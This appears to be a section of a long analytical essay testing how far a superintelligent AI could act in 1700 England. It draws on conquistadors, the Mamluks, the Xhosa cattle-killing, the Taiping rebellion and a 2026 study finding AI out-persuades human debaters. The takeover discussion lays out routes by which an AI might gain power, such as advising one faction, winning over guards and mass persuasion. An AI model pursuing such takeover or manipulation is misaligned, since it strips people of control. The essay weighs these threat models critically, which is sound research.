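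People have done informative experiments with very simple equipment. Around 1600, Galileo could not time a falling ball accurately, so he rolled balls down a gentle slope, which slowed the motion without changing its pattern. He measured time by weighing the water that ran out of a vessel. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind took twelve sailors with scurvy, divided them into pairs and gave each pair a different remedy. Within a week the two who ate oranges and lemons had largely recovered. Lind tested all six remedies together in a fortnight, whereas testing them one after another for the same length of time would have taken twelve weeks.

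A good test can also settle many questions at once. Suppose one barrel of wine in 1,000 contains poison. Testing the barrels one at a time could take 999 tests, but mixing drops from half the barrels, testing the mixture and continuing to halve the suspects takes only ten. The factor by which this reduces the number of tests grows with the number of barrels, whereas Luuk says that more informative tests would reduce it only by a constant factor. His perfect chooser would need even fewer tests because it would test the poisoned barrel first, but no real agent knows in advance which barrel that is.

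So the model probably underestimates what a brilliant mind could do with the tools of its time. But such a mind would still have to wait for crops and animals to grow. Wheat in England ripened once a year, and a cattle breeder in 1700 had to wait more than two years for a heifer to have a calf of her own.

### Models that have read only old texts

Researchers can now build a rough version of Aristotle's pupil by training a language model only on text from before a certain date. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on nothing later than 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

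The best-documented attempt at such a model has a later cutoff. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They tested whether related models of various sizes, which should never have seen a computer program, could learn to write Python from a few examples. Performance improved slowly with model size, but all the correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. One model, given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, wrote the decoding function by changing a plus to a minus. This small success suggests some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation.

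Nobody seems to have published a case of such a model making a major discovery that was first made after its cutoff. Such a result would also be hard to trust, because misdated documents and modern footnotes bring later facts into the training text. Talkie, for example, contains information about the New Deal, the United Nations and the division of Germany after the war. Levine and colleagues also used current Claude models to train it for conversation, which could also have introduced modern ideas.

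Smaller models have earlier cutoffs. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces one with 7.24 billion parameters and compares it with others trained on texts ending as early as 1875. Michael Hla's *GPT-1905* is closer to Hassabis's question. Its training texts cover Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron, but not special relativity, which Einstein published later in 1905. It has 3.29 billion parameters, about an eighth as many as the laptop model in the river town.

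These models are poor stand-ins for a genius. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models represent the past, the conversational version of talkie scored 22.6 on knowledge questions, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. The original version does much better when the test measures which answer the model assigns the highest probability, so part of the problem is in producing answers. Poorly scanned training text also limits these models. Levine and colleagues found that training on text from ordinary scanning software was 30 per cent as efficient as training on text that people had typed out, though simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent.

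Talkie was also trained on far more text than any scholar could read. At 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, a person would need over 4,000 years to get through its 260 billion tokens. This makes it closer to a very well-read person of modest ability than to Ball's child, so we can learn little from its failures about what a brilliant mind could do. Levine and colleagues plan much larger versions and estimate they can collect over a trillion tokens of old text. If a larger model with a clean 1911 cutoff proposed general relativity, that would be strong evidence against the idea that missing experiments were the obstacle. A more direct test of Ball's view would let the model request new measurements and count how many it needed.

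### A mind that arrives with a library

Alon agrees with Ball about the child but thinks the child is the wrong comparison, because a real AI starts with much of humanity's written knowledge. Alon instead imagines an alien mind, far more intelligent than any human, in a data centre with a library of that knowledge while the rest of the world stands still. If it runs 10,000 copies of itself, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, it does 100,000 days, or about 274 years, of mental work in a day.

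Alon is right that the child is a poor model of an AI. His own version is weak for a different reason, because nobody can run an experiment in a frozen world. The 274 years are also the combined total for all the copies. Each copy gets only ten days to think, so reasoning in which each step depends on the last would advance far less than it would in 274 continuous years. In the river town, a full rack running eighteen copies at the same speed would do about half a year of thinking a day for as long as the fuel lasted.

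Written knowledge can hold discoveries that nobody has noticed. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson, who had no medical training, read that fish oil makes blood flow more easily and that people with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off blood to the fingers, have unusually thick blood. He was the first to connect the two findings, and he suggested fish oil as a treatment. Doctors still had to test the idea, and a small trial three years later found that fish oil helped some patients.

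An AI in 1700 would already have read about most of the important connections. For example, it would know that germs cause disease, and know the experiments that support this, without having to infer it. Ball's obstacle therefore mostly disappears for everything people had discovered by 2026. It remains for facts that no book contains, such as how the local ore behaves in a furnace or which of the shipowner's clerks steals. The AI would have to learn those by having someone look, as Aristotle's pupil would.

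### Newton at the Mint

Isaac Newton, living in England in 1700, had a brilliant mind but no modern knowledge. He was 57 and had already published his laws of motion and gravity. He had also spent decades on alchemy and written about a million words on it without learning to make gold, since nobody yet knew what an element was. When he tried to predict the Moon's position accurately enough for navigation, he had to ask the Astronomer Royal, John Flamsteed, for observations, and the two men quarreled over them.

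Newton did seriously harm some people. In 1696 a political friend found him a post at the Royal Mint, where he hunted counterfeiters, questioned witnesses and carefully built cases. One of the men he pursued, William Chaloner, was hanged in 1699. Newton's intelligence helped him collect the evidence, but his office gave him the power to use it, and a much less intelligent official could also have got Chaloner hanged.

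Aristotle also taught Alexander of Macedon, starting in about 343 BC, when the boy was 13. Alexander went on to destroy the city of Thebes, sell most of its surviving people into slavery and conquer the Persian empire, all with the technology of his time. He was clearly gifted, but he had also inherited a kingdom and the best army in Greece from his father. A potter's son, even with an IQ of 1,000, would have had to persuade people to give him that kind of power.

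## Small forces that took over large societies

Alexander inherited his army, but some later conquerors started with a few hundred men far from home and still brought down states of millions. Kokotajlo (2020) uses three of them, Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean, to argue that an AI could take over the world without first becoming stronger than everyone else combined. He concedes that a lone time traveller would be much worse off than they were.

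In a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo argued that the conquistadors are counterexamples to the view that an AI starting in a laboratory with very little money would need godlike intelligence or technology to overpower the rest of the world. Their technology was better than their opponents', but not hugely so, and they knew little about the places they invaded. He suspects they compensated with cunning strategy and diplomacy learned from earlier conquests.

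Kokotajlo supports this with a thought experiment. Suppose Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home. Kokotajlo doubts they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. That is plausible, but the reason could be local rivalries rather than cunning. Each city already had reason to fear its rivals' warriors, whereas the Spaniards belonged to no local side and could ally with several at once.

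### What the three men had

Kokotajlo warns that he is not a historian, and he wrote the post after reading only Wikipedia articles. Most of his numbers are accurate, though some need correcting.

| | Cortés in Mexico | Pizarro in Peru | Afonso at Malacca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men at the start | About 500 | 168 at the decisive ambush | About 1,200, some of them Indian |
| Ships | 11 | 3 from Panama | About 18 |
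| Horses | 16 | 62 | Few if any |
| Guns | 13 handguns, about 14 mostly small cannon | About a dozen handguns, a few small cannon | Heavy guns on the ships |
| Opponent | Empire of about 6 million | Empire of about 10 million | Trading city of perhaps 100,000 |
| Time | Two and a half years to take the capital | One year to take the capital, 40 to take the last stronghold | Under two months |

*Masters of the Land* (Fabian, 2024) gives the number of ships, horses and men that left Cuba with Cortés in February 1519. Kokotajlo gives 13 horses instead of 16, which hardly matters. The population of the Aztec empire is much less certain. *Conquest of the Incas* (Lakeman, 2025) gives 6 million, but historians' estimates differ several-fold.

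Pizarro faced the worst odds. The Inca army outside the town of Cajamarca numbered 80,000, according to Patten's *The Last Days of the Incas*, a librarian's note on Kim MacQuarrie's history of the same name. But only a few thousand of them, mostly unarmed, followed the emperor Atahualpa into the town square, where Pizarro ambushed them in November 1532 and took Atahualpa hostage. The Spaniards reached the capital, Cuzco, within a year. A 36-year guerrilla war followed, according to Wiener's *The Last Days of the Incas*, an interview with MacQuarrie. Backlist's reading list, *The Conquest of the Incas*, recommends a book by Gonzalo Lamana that explains why Incas still ruled in Cuzco about 25 years after the ambush. The speed of the conquest therefore depends a good deal on what counts as its end.

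Kokotajlo overstates Portuguese success in saying that by 1513 Afonso had carried out the plan to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. Afonso took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, but he failed to take Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, in 1513, and he secured Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, only in 1515. He also had strong ships with heavy guns, so he could usually choose where to fight and leave when it went badly. For example, he lost Goa in May 1510 and retook it with a larger fleet in November.

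### Thirteen ships on a lake

The siege of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, shows how such a small force could do so much. The city stood on an island in Lake Texcoco, joined to the shore by narrow causeways. Cortés entered it as a guest in November 1519, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and stayed for about six months. While he was away at the coast, his deputy ordered a massacre of unarmed nobles at a festival, and the city's people, the Mexica, rose against the Spaniards. The Spaniards fled along a causeway on the night of 30 June 1520, and the Mexica killed hundreds of them and well over a thousand of their native allies.

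To take the city, the Spaniards had to control the lake. Horses were almost useless on the causeways, and men in canoes could attack from both sides. In September 1520 Cortés told his shipwright, Martín López, to build 13 brigantines, small ships with sails and oars. López had already built vessels on the lake with the help of many native carpenters (Trejo and Pinzon, 2020). Moctezuma went hunting in those vessels and admired how they combined sails with oars.

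The timber came from Tlaxcala, an independent state hostile to the Mexica and more than 60 miles from the lake. Local people felled the oaks and pines and shaped the planks under López's direction, with a number on each piece. Another 1,000 porters fetched sails, rigging, nails and anchors from the coast, where Cortés had dismantled his own ships to stop his men from leaving. López then had at least one brigantine assembled on a dammed river to check that it floated, and then taken apart.

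In February 1521 at least 8,000 porters carried the pieces to Texcoco, a city on the eastern shore, while 2,000 more carried food and about 20,000 warriors guarded them. The column was more than six miles long, and only 215 of the people in it, about 0.7 per cent, were Spaniards.

The shipyard stood well inland, which was sensible because the Mexica tried to sabotage it at least three times, but the ships therefore needed a canal. Ixtlilxochitl, who ruled Texcoco, supplied the workers, and they dug one 9,100 feet long, 12 feet wide and 12 feet deep. Two early chroniclers claim that 400,000 people worked on it, while modern historians prefer 40,000. The sources also report about 8,000 workers a day for 50 days, which makes 400,000 days of work, so the chroniclers may have been counting days of work rather than people. Even with 8,000 workers a day, each would have dug only about a tenth of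 a cubic metre a day, so either the daily figure is still too high or much of the labour went into lining the walls and building the 12 dams that raised the water.

The ships reached the lake on 28 April. Mira Caballos (2021) describes a fleet of 13 ships and some 2,000 canoes from Texcoco, which used a third of the Spaniards and most of their artillery. The ships sank Mexica canoes and helped cut off the city's food and water. But they could not enter the shallows, and the Mexica drove stakes into the lake bed to ground them. Their safety therefore depended largely on the allied canoes around them. The city fell on 13 August 1521.

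Fabian argues that the native peoples were the true masters of this operation, through their knowledge of water and timber as well as their labour. The evidence for their labour is strong, but their leading role in the engineering is partly inferred, for example from the fact that no Spaniard claimed to have worked on the canal. Trejo (2021) also thinks the Spaniards clearly relied on local knowledge of boats and the lake, but admits that the chronicles don't mention it. Both inferences are reasonable, since people there had built canals and dams for centuries and many of the Spaniards came from dry country.

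### What they could not replace

The Spaniards brought steel, guns, crossbows, horses, the ships' metal fittings and López's training. They also brought experience of other wars. In 1502 the Spanish general Gonzalo Fernández de Córdoba moved ships overland to attack Taranto in Italy, and two veterans of his campaigns served with Cortés. Fabian mentions this to show that Cortés probably did not invent the plan. It also fits Kokotajlo's claim that the conquerors' advantage came largely from experience.

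The Spaniards got nearly everything else from local people. Native allies supplied the food, the porters, the guides and most of the fighters. The historians Michel Oudijk and Matthew Restall estimate that at least 24,000 allies took part in the siege, and Kokotajlo gives 80,000 to 200,000. Cortés had about 900 Spaniards, so even on the lowest figure the allies made up 96 per cent of the army. Some Spaniards replaced their metal armour with local cotton armour, which Kokotajlo says was more comfortable and almost as good. Bernal Díaz, one of the soldiers, recalled that towns around Texcoco made copper-headed copies of Spanish crossbow bolts and delivered more than 50,000 in eight days.

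Nobody in Mexico smelted iron, however, so nobody could replace a sword, a nail or a gun barrel. The Mexica could only reuse captured sword blades, which they tied to long poles and used against the horses. The Spaniards couldn't breed new horses quickly either. Díaz counted about 440 Spanish survivors and some 20 horses after the flight from the city. By the start of the siege Cortés had twice as many men and 86 horses, because more of both had arrived by sea.

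Kokotajlo writes that all three conquests were "more or less completed without support from home", which is true in the sense that Spain never fought as a nation. But the governor of Cuba sent perhaps 900 men to arrest Cortés, who defeated them, recruited the survivors and took their horses and guns. Kokotajlo can fairly credit Cortés with skill, but it would have been no use without a colony close enough to send a second fleet, and the computer in the river town has no such colony.

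### Disease and divided empires

The most common objection to Kokotajlo is that disease was the main cause of these conquests. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, probably with the force from Cuba, and spread through Tenochtitlan that autumn. It killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac, and perhaps a quarter or more of the population. In Peru an epidemic, possibly also smallpox, had probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac a few years before Pizarro arrived. Huayna Capac's sons then fought a civil war over the succession, and Atahualpa had just won it when Pizarro met him.

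Kokotajlo added the caveat "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to his conclusion after two readers raised the point. He later withdrew the caveat, saying that he had read three giant history books and that his original claims were correct.

The dates partly support him. Tlaxcala allied itself with Cortés in September 1519, and he held Moctezuma by the end of that year, all before smallpox arrived. Disease killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. It also can't explain Afonso's victories, because the people of the Indian Ocean had lived with the same diseases as the Portuguese. But Cortés's first stay in Tenochtitlan ended in a disastrous flight before the epidemic, and he captured the city after it. By then he also had the ships and far more allies, so we can't tell from this case how he would have done without smallpox.

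Kokotajlo also replied that the victories would be impressive even if disease had reduced the empires' strength by 90 per cent. A force that seemed to beat an enemy 10,000 times its size would still have beaten one 1,000 times its size. His critic answered that a society that loses nine people in ten also loses commanders and officials, so its power falls by much more than 90 per cent. The critic is probably right about such a society, but Mexico in 1521 had not lost nearly that many people. Historians who give figures around 90 per cent usually mean the whole first century after contact.

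The edit doesn't name the books, so it is hard to say how much recent research lay behind the withdrawal. In a follow-up post, *predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo says he is reading a classic 1,400-page history of both conquests by a blind Harvard historian. This is William Prescott's work from the 1840s. Kokotajlo wrote down his predictions before reading it, which helps guard against bias. But Prescott praises Cortés's "daring genius", and Fabian and other recent historians reject that kind of account.

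Those historians agree with Kokotajlo that technology alone does not explain the conquests and that alliances were essential, but they disagree with him about who was using whom. The Spaniards were a small share of the fighters in a war between Mexican cities. Restall argues that Ixtlilxochitl joined them to win the throne of Texcoco and then make it the capital of his own empire. When the Tlaxcalans brought the ships' timbers into Texcoco, they shouted "Castile and Tlaxcala!", which suggests they saw themselves as equal partners.

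In his talk, Kokotajlo gives a description of takeover that fits this research better: "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A contender offers a better focus for people's loyalty than rival claimants, wins a battle, gains allies and takes them into the next one. This still leaves open why the Spaniards came out on top rather than Texcoco or Tlaxcala. Kokotajlo raises the question himself and answers that the Spaniards, despite their feuds, must have been united in the ways that mattered. Part of the answer is surely that more Spaniards kept arriving while epidemics kept killing their allies.

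Spanish control also spread slowly after the capital fell. In 1565 the leaders of Tlaxcala were still demanding rewards for their help, including the freedom from tribute that they said Cortés had promised them. The crown granted some privileges but still took 8,000 bushels of maize a year. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697, three years before the crate reaches the river town.

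### The expeditions that failed

If we study only successful conquerors, conquest will look easy. Kokotajlo anticipates this problem. He knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted a similar case from the same period, and found Afonso after about twenty minutes of searching. This is some protection against picking convenient examples, but it doesn't show how many attempts failed. His post says there were few failures. In the talk he said that perhaps six to twelve parties wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and that he didn't have a full answer for the rest of the world.

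Some of the men who failed had every advantage he describes. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four came back. Hernando de Soto, who had ridden with Pizarro at Cajamarca, took more than 600 men to Florida in 1539. He died beside the Mississippi three years later, and only about half his men survived. In Chile, the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia, in 1553 and kept much of their land for three more centuries.

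Kokotajlo could reply that these men faced a different task, because Florida had no great empire to conquer. That difference is a reason to think an empire can be easier to take than a country without one. Pizarro seized Atahualpa, whom millions of people obeyed, and could give orders through him. De Soto also seized local chiefs, but each had authority only over his own people, so the Spaniards had to begin again after a few days' march.

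### Tanegashima, 1543

A technical lead lasts longer when the other side lacks the skills to copy it. In 1543 a Chinese ship carrying two or three Portuguese traders reached Tanegashima, an island in southern Japan. The traders had matchlocks, guns in which a slow-burning cord lights the powder. The island's lord, Tokitaka, bought two and told his smiths to copy them.

The main source is the *Teppōki*, a history that Tokitaka's family commissioned in 1606, so parts of it may be legend. In its account, the smiths could copy the gun's shape but didn't know how to close the rear end of the barrel. The Portuguese used a screwed plug there, and Japanese smiths had apparently never made screws. The next year a Portuguese ship brought a smith who showed them how. Within a little over a year, smiths on the island had made several dozen guns. Workshops elsewhere took up the technique, and in 1575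 the warlord Oda Nobunaga brought at least a thousand gunners to the battle of Nagashino.

Japan already had steel, charcoal and some of the world's best smiths, so one missing technique delayed the work by only about a year. In Mexico the same two guns would have been useless as patterns, because people there did not know how to make iron. Even the Japanese smiths, who had a finished gun to copy, needed somebody to show them one step.

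England in 1700 was much more like Japan, where the Portuguese gained trade and converts but no territory, than like Mexico. English gunsmiths and clockmakers already used screws, so a new weapon, such as the time traveller's rifle bullets, would have given its owner only a short lead.

### The Mamluks of Egypt

The Mamluks took over a large society without invading it. *Mamluk* is Arabic for "owned". From the ninth century, Muslim rulers bought foreign boys, many of them Turks from the steppes, converted them to Islam, trained them for years as soldiers and then freed them. The rulers expected a soldier with no relatives in the country to be loyal to the man who had raised him. In the 1240s al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt, distrusted his own family, so he bought about a thousand such boys and housed them in a fortress on an island in the Nile.

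Louis IX of France invaded Egypt in 1249, and the sultan died during the campaign. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, concealed the death with the help of a few officials and commanders. The Mamluks did the most to defeat the crusaders and took Louis prisoner. When the dead sultan's son, Turanshah, arrived, he began replacing his father's officers with his own men, and the Mamluks killed him on 2 May 1250. They put Shajar al-Durr on the throne but soon replaced her with one of their own commanders. To calm the old dynasty's supporters, they also made a young boy from that family sultan in name only.

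These soldiers already had weapons, horses, a fortress and officers used to giving orders, and the state they took over was paying for all of it. Their training had made them loyal to al-Salih, but not to his son. Mamluks went on to rule Egypt for 267 years, under 47 sultans who reigned for less than six years each on average.

The Mamluks depended on other people throughout their rule. Peasants grew the food and paid the taxes. The sons of Mamluks normally could not become Mamluks, because they were born free and Muslim, so the regime had to keep buying boys abroad. Many came from the lands north of the Black Sea on Genoese ships, through straits that the Byzantine emperor controlled. In the 1260s Sultan Baybars negotiated with the emperor to keep that route open. Egypt was also short of timber and iron, which Italian merchants sold to it despite papal bans.

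So a small group can rule for centuries without being self-sufficient, as long as other people produce what it needs and are willing to sell it. A machine that can't build its own chips could in principle rule the same way in a world that makes chips, but in 1700 it would have nobody to buy them from.

### Conquest without hands

Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover could look like a war between two groups of humans, only one of which has AI advisers, rather than robots fighting people. The group with the advisers wins, and the advisers then somehow become the real rulers.

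The first half of that could happen in the river town. A model could work out who resents whom, draft a different offer for each possible ally and plan several moves ahead. It would not need an interpreter, whereas Cortés relied heavily on a native woman, Malintzin, to interpret and advise. England also had divisions that a conqueror could exploit. The Jacobites regarded William III as a usurper and wanted to restore the exiled Catholic king, James II, or his son. In July 1700 the last young Protestant heir died, which left the succession uncertain. A Jacobite lord with an unusually good adviser might have started a civil war, and wars then could kill tens of thousands of people. But Parliament, the army and the Church would not all have obeyed whoever captured the king.

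The second half is much harder. The conquistadors had bodies and weapons, so they could take hostages, as Pizarro did with Atahualpa, punish an ally who changed sides and fight beside those who stayed. Cortés and Pizarro also claimed to represent a distant king, which helped them get an audience with the emperors. The laptop represents nobody, and anyone in the room can pick it up. Its patron could lock it in a chest. Even after he won the war, the laptop could only give advice, and he would control the soldiers.

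The officers Turanshah wanted to replace were able to kill him because they had swords. A lord who stopped consulting the laptop would be safe from the AI unless it had already won over his guards.

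## Mass harm caused by words alone

The machine in the river town has only words, but they are enough to win over a guard. It can write on its screen, print if it came with a printer and, with ordinary speech software, talk to people who cannot read. In the nineteenth century, two people with no office, army or fortune each described visions to their neighbours. About 40,000 people died in one case and tens of millions in the other.

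### Nongqawuse and the cattle

In April 1856 a teenage Xhosa girl named Nongqawuse went to guard the crops from birds near the Gxarha river, in what is now the Eastern Cape of South Africa. She came back with a message from two strangers who had given the names of men long dead. The strangers said the Xhosa had to kill all their cattle, because people defiled by witchcraft had raised them. The Xhosa also had to stop planting crops and to build new houses, grain pits and cattle pens. Then the dead would rise and healthy new herds would appear.

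Nongqawuse's message could easily have stayed within her homestead, but her uncle Mhlakaza took it to the chiefs, and visitors began to arrive. The two of them led people to the river and pointed out black shapes in the water, which they said were the new people waiting to rise. Some visitors left certain that she was a fraud. King Sarhili believed her and put his authority behind the order to kill the cattle, destroy the stored corn and leave the fields unsown. *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1986) reports that most Xhosa never met Nongqawuse and had to rely on rumour.

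The dead did not rise in mid-August 1856, the first date she gave. Sarhili said this was because people had sold cattle instead of sacrificing them. When the prophecy failed again in November, January and February, believers blamed the minority who still had herds, because they thought the new cattle could not come until all the old ones were dead. Some men killed their animals because relatives threatened them with spears. Chiefs who refused to take part lost most of their followers to rivals who believed. The movement ended only after the prophecy failed for the last time in May 1857, by which time people had missed an entire sowing season.

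*The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1987) estimates that the Xhosa slaughtered 400,000 cattle, that 40,000 people starved and that at least 40,000 more left home to look for food. These figures are uncertain. The cattle figure comes from a letter an official wrote in January 1857, four months before the killing stopped, and the death figure comes from a newspaper and a bishop, though Peires says both agree with his own estimates. *The Colonial Dynamic* (McArthur, 2005) gives 80,000 deaths. Peires also writes that about 85 per cent of all Xhosa men obeyed, but his earlier calculation covers only the seven worst-affected chiefdoms in British Kaffraria, the part of the country Britain had annexed, and counts almost every man who had gone by December 1857 as a believer.

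### How much did the message add?

The Xhosa were desperate before Nongqawuse made her prophecy. They had lost land in one war after another, and in the latest, from 1850 to 1853, British troops had burned their crops and seized their cattle. Then a ship from Europe brought lungsickness, an incurable disease that killed about 100,000 of their cattle. In 1855 at least five other prophets were already telling people to kill their herds.

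The disease reached herds at different times, which helps to separate its effect from that of the message. Chief Anta's cattle, high in the hills, stayed healthy, and his was the only Xhosa chiefdom that took no part in the killing. Chief Feni opposed the killing for almost a year, but he began to slaughter his cattle in April 1857, when his own herd fell sick, although the prophecy had already failed several times. Peires concludes that the movement could not have happened without lungsickness, but the disease spread across Africa without causing anything similar elsewhere. The Mfengu, allies of the British Cape Colony, reported losing at least 90 per cent of their cattle, and almost all of them refused to kill the rest.

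The historian JJ Klaas argues, in eNCA's *Colonial narratives*, that people killed their cattle to halt the disease and not only because of a prophecy. This is a sensible explanation for slaughtering a sick herd, but it does not explain why people destroyed corn or stopped planting, which must have made the famine far worse. The prophecy seems to have turned a local precaution into a national programme with a deadline, and given believers a reason to threaten anyone who refused to take part.

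It also fitted what people already believed. The Xhosa thought that the dead remained close to the living, and missionaries had spent decades telling them about the resurrection. Peires identifies Mhlakaza as Wilhelm Goliath, a Christian convert and former servant of an archdeacon, which would have made him well placed to combine the two traditions. Davies (2007), in *Raising the dead*, calls this identification a "delusion". The argument that the two traditions mixed does not depend on who Mhlakaza was, since King Sarhili had questioned a missionary closely about the crucifixion.

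Historians and Xhosa speakers have also argued about who was to blame. Colonial officials claimed that the chiefs had planned the cattle killing to start a war. The Xhosa writer William Gqoba attacked this theory in 1888, as Bradford and Qotole recount in *A great debate*. Xhosa speakers today tend to see a colonial conspiracy, according to *The Xhosa Cattle Killing and the Politics of Memory*. Peires doubts that the governor, Sir George Grey, plotted the killing, but holds him and the colonists responsible. In his view, they had made people desperate, and Grey then used the famine to speed up the conquest (Kros 2022, *Jeff Peires Reprises 'The Dead Will Arise' for History in Public Life*). Kros adds that another historian, Helen Bradford, thinks the secondary literature has neglected Nongqawuse and the prophecies' criticism of Xhosa society. There is less doubt that the colony gave nearly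 all the land the Xhosa had left to its own African clients and to white settlers, whose removal the prophecies had promised.

### Hong Xiuquan's kingdom

Hong Xiuquan, a village schoolteacher in southern China, fell ill in 1837 after failing the civil service examinations for the third time. While ill, he dreamed that an old man in heaven gave him a sword and told him to kill demons. In 1843, after a fourth failure, he studied a Christian pamphlet he had picked up years earlier near an examination hall. He decided that the old man was God and that he himself was the younger brother of Jesus.

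Hong would have had little effect without his friend Feng Yunshan, a better organiser, though Canton (2020) traces the whole war back to a failed exam. Feng went to Thistle Mountain, a poor district in Guangxi province, and built up the God Worshipping Society there. Its members were mostly poor farmers, miners and charcoal burners, and many were Hakka, a marginalised group to which Hong also belonged. They had reason to join a group that could defend them against hostile neighbours and bandits in the hills. The society had about 20,000 members by 1850, according to Everything Everywhere's *The Taiping Rebellion*, which says that official persecution then turned a religious movement into an armed revolt.

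In January 1851 Hong proclaimed the Taiping Heavenly Kingdom. His followers pooled their property in a common treasury and lived under harsh military discipline. They fought their way north, gathering recruits, and in March 1853 captured Nanjing, which was their capital for eleven years. Both sides stripped the countryside for supplies, and hunger and disease probably killed more people than battle did. Most estimates of the death toll are between 20 and 30 million, but some are as low as 10 million or as high as 100 million. The historian Tobie Meyer-Fong, quoted by IFLScience, traces the figure of "tens of millions" to Western observers of the time.

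Meyer-Fong says visions inspired the war, while social dislocation, ethnic hatred and anger at the state fuelled it. Other revolts of the period support this view. The Nian in the north and the Miao in the south-west fought the same dynasty for years without sharing Hong's religion, so China would probably have had serious rebellions even without his message. The comparison is imperfect because the Taiping armies kept imperial troops busy, which made it easier for others to rebel. Hong's message gave scattered, quarrelling groups a common cause and a reason to march on a distant capital.

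Hong soon lost control of the message. In 1848, with Feng under arrest and Hong away, a charcoal burner named Yang Xiuqing began to go into trances and speak as God the Father. Hong accepted the voice as genuine. Later, in Nanjing, Yang spoke as God to order that Hong be beaten, and relented after Hong lay down to receive the blows. In 1856 rival commanders killed Yang, apparently with Hong's approval, and then massacred thousands of his followers. Hong died in June 1864, and imperial troops took Nanjing the next month.

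### Fourteen minutes with a chatbot

Neither prophet was a trained persuader. Current AI models are measurably good at persuasion, at least in typed conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a partner for about 14 minutes and then rated it again. The partner was a person or an AI arguing for the proposal or, in the control group, an AI chatting about a non-political topic. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

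| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion against control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants were very bad at noticing false ones.

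In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the persuasive effect wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When people were offered another £1 about four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had detectably increased the share they gave.

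Other research is mixed. A 2023 review found that early AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average, while more recent studies suggest that newer ones can match or beat ordinary online workers. Earlier work by members of the team behind the contest with experts found that a change in attitude does not reliably predict a change in behaviour. An independent repeat of the contest would be valuable, particularly because the team has released only 24 example conversations, so outsiders cannot check most of what the AI said.

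The participants in these experiments were paid volunteers who talked to a stranger with nobody watching and gave away only pennies. A Xhosa farmer deciding whether to kill his family's cattle had far more to lose and far more reason to hope for a miracle, and he had to decide in front of his relatives, his chief and armed neighbours. The experiments therefore leave out the social pressure that contributed heavily to both movements. They show that an AI can make a good first impression, but they didn't test whether anyone would fight for it five years later.

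### One talking machine in England

If each such conversation took 14 minutes, the laptop could hold about 34 in an eight-hour day, or roughly 10,000 in a 300-day working year. Talking to everyone in England once would take five centuries, far longer than the laptop would last.

The AI might also lose its main advantage, speed. It could write 294 words in about 20 seconds, faster than anyone could read them, but in 1700 fewer than half of English men and about a quarter of women could sign their names, so most people would have to listen. Speaking those 294 words at an ordinary pace takes two minutes, and a preacher can talk just as fast. In the experiments, an AI without its speed was about as persuasive as a very good debater, and England already had many good preachers.

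A printed pamphlet could reach far more people and be read aloud in any alehouse. But its author could not answer objections or correct a reader who, like Hong, drew strange conclusions from it.

The authorities would also pay attention. Press licensing ended in 1695, but some pamphlets were still dangerous to print. The government had hanged a London printer, William Anderton, for Jacobite pamphlets in 1693, and treason remained a capital crime. Consulting an evil spirit was also a capital crime under an Act of 1604, and a frightened neighbour might well call the laptop an evil spirit. English courts had almost stopped hanging people for witchcraft by 1700, but a magistrate could still seize the laptop, and a mob could smash it.

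That would stop the machine but not necessarily the movement. In 1819 the British imprisoned an earlier Xhosa prophet, Nxele, on Robben Island, and he drowned trying to escape. Almost forty years later people still expected him to return, and some believed he was leading the Russian army against Britain in the Crimea. His contemporary Ntsikana preached peace and obedience to God, and *Nxele, Ntsikana and the Origins of the Xhosa Religious Reaction* (Peires, 1979) traces two opposed traditions to the two men. The same hard times could produce either tradition, so which message a machine chose would matter.

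Its owner might choose differently. Whoever has the laptop decides who may talk to it and which answers to pass on, much as Mhlakaza acted as go-between for Nongqawuse and the chiefs. An owner could also invent answers, as Yang did when he spoke for God, and few people could check. Hackenburg and colleagues expect companies that supply persuasive AI to gain similar power, because these companies can decide what their models will argue for.

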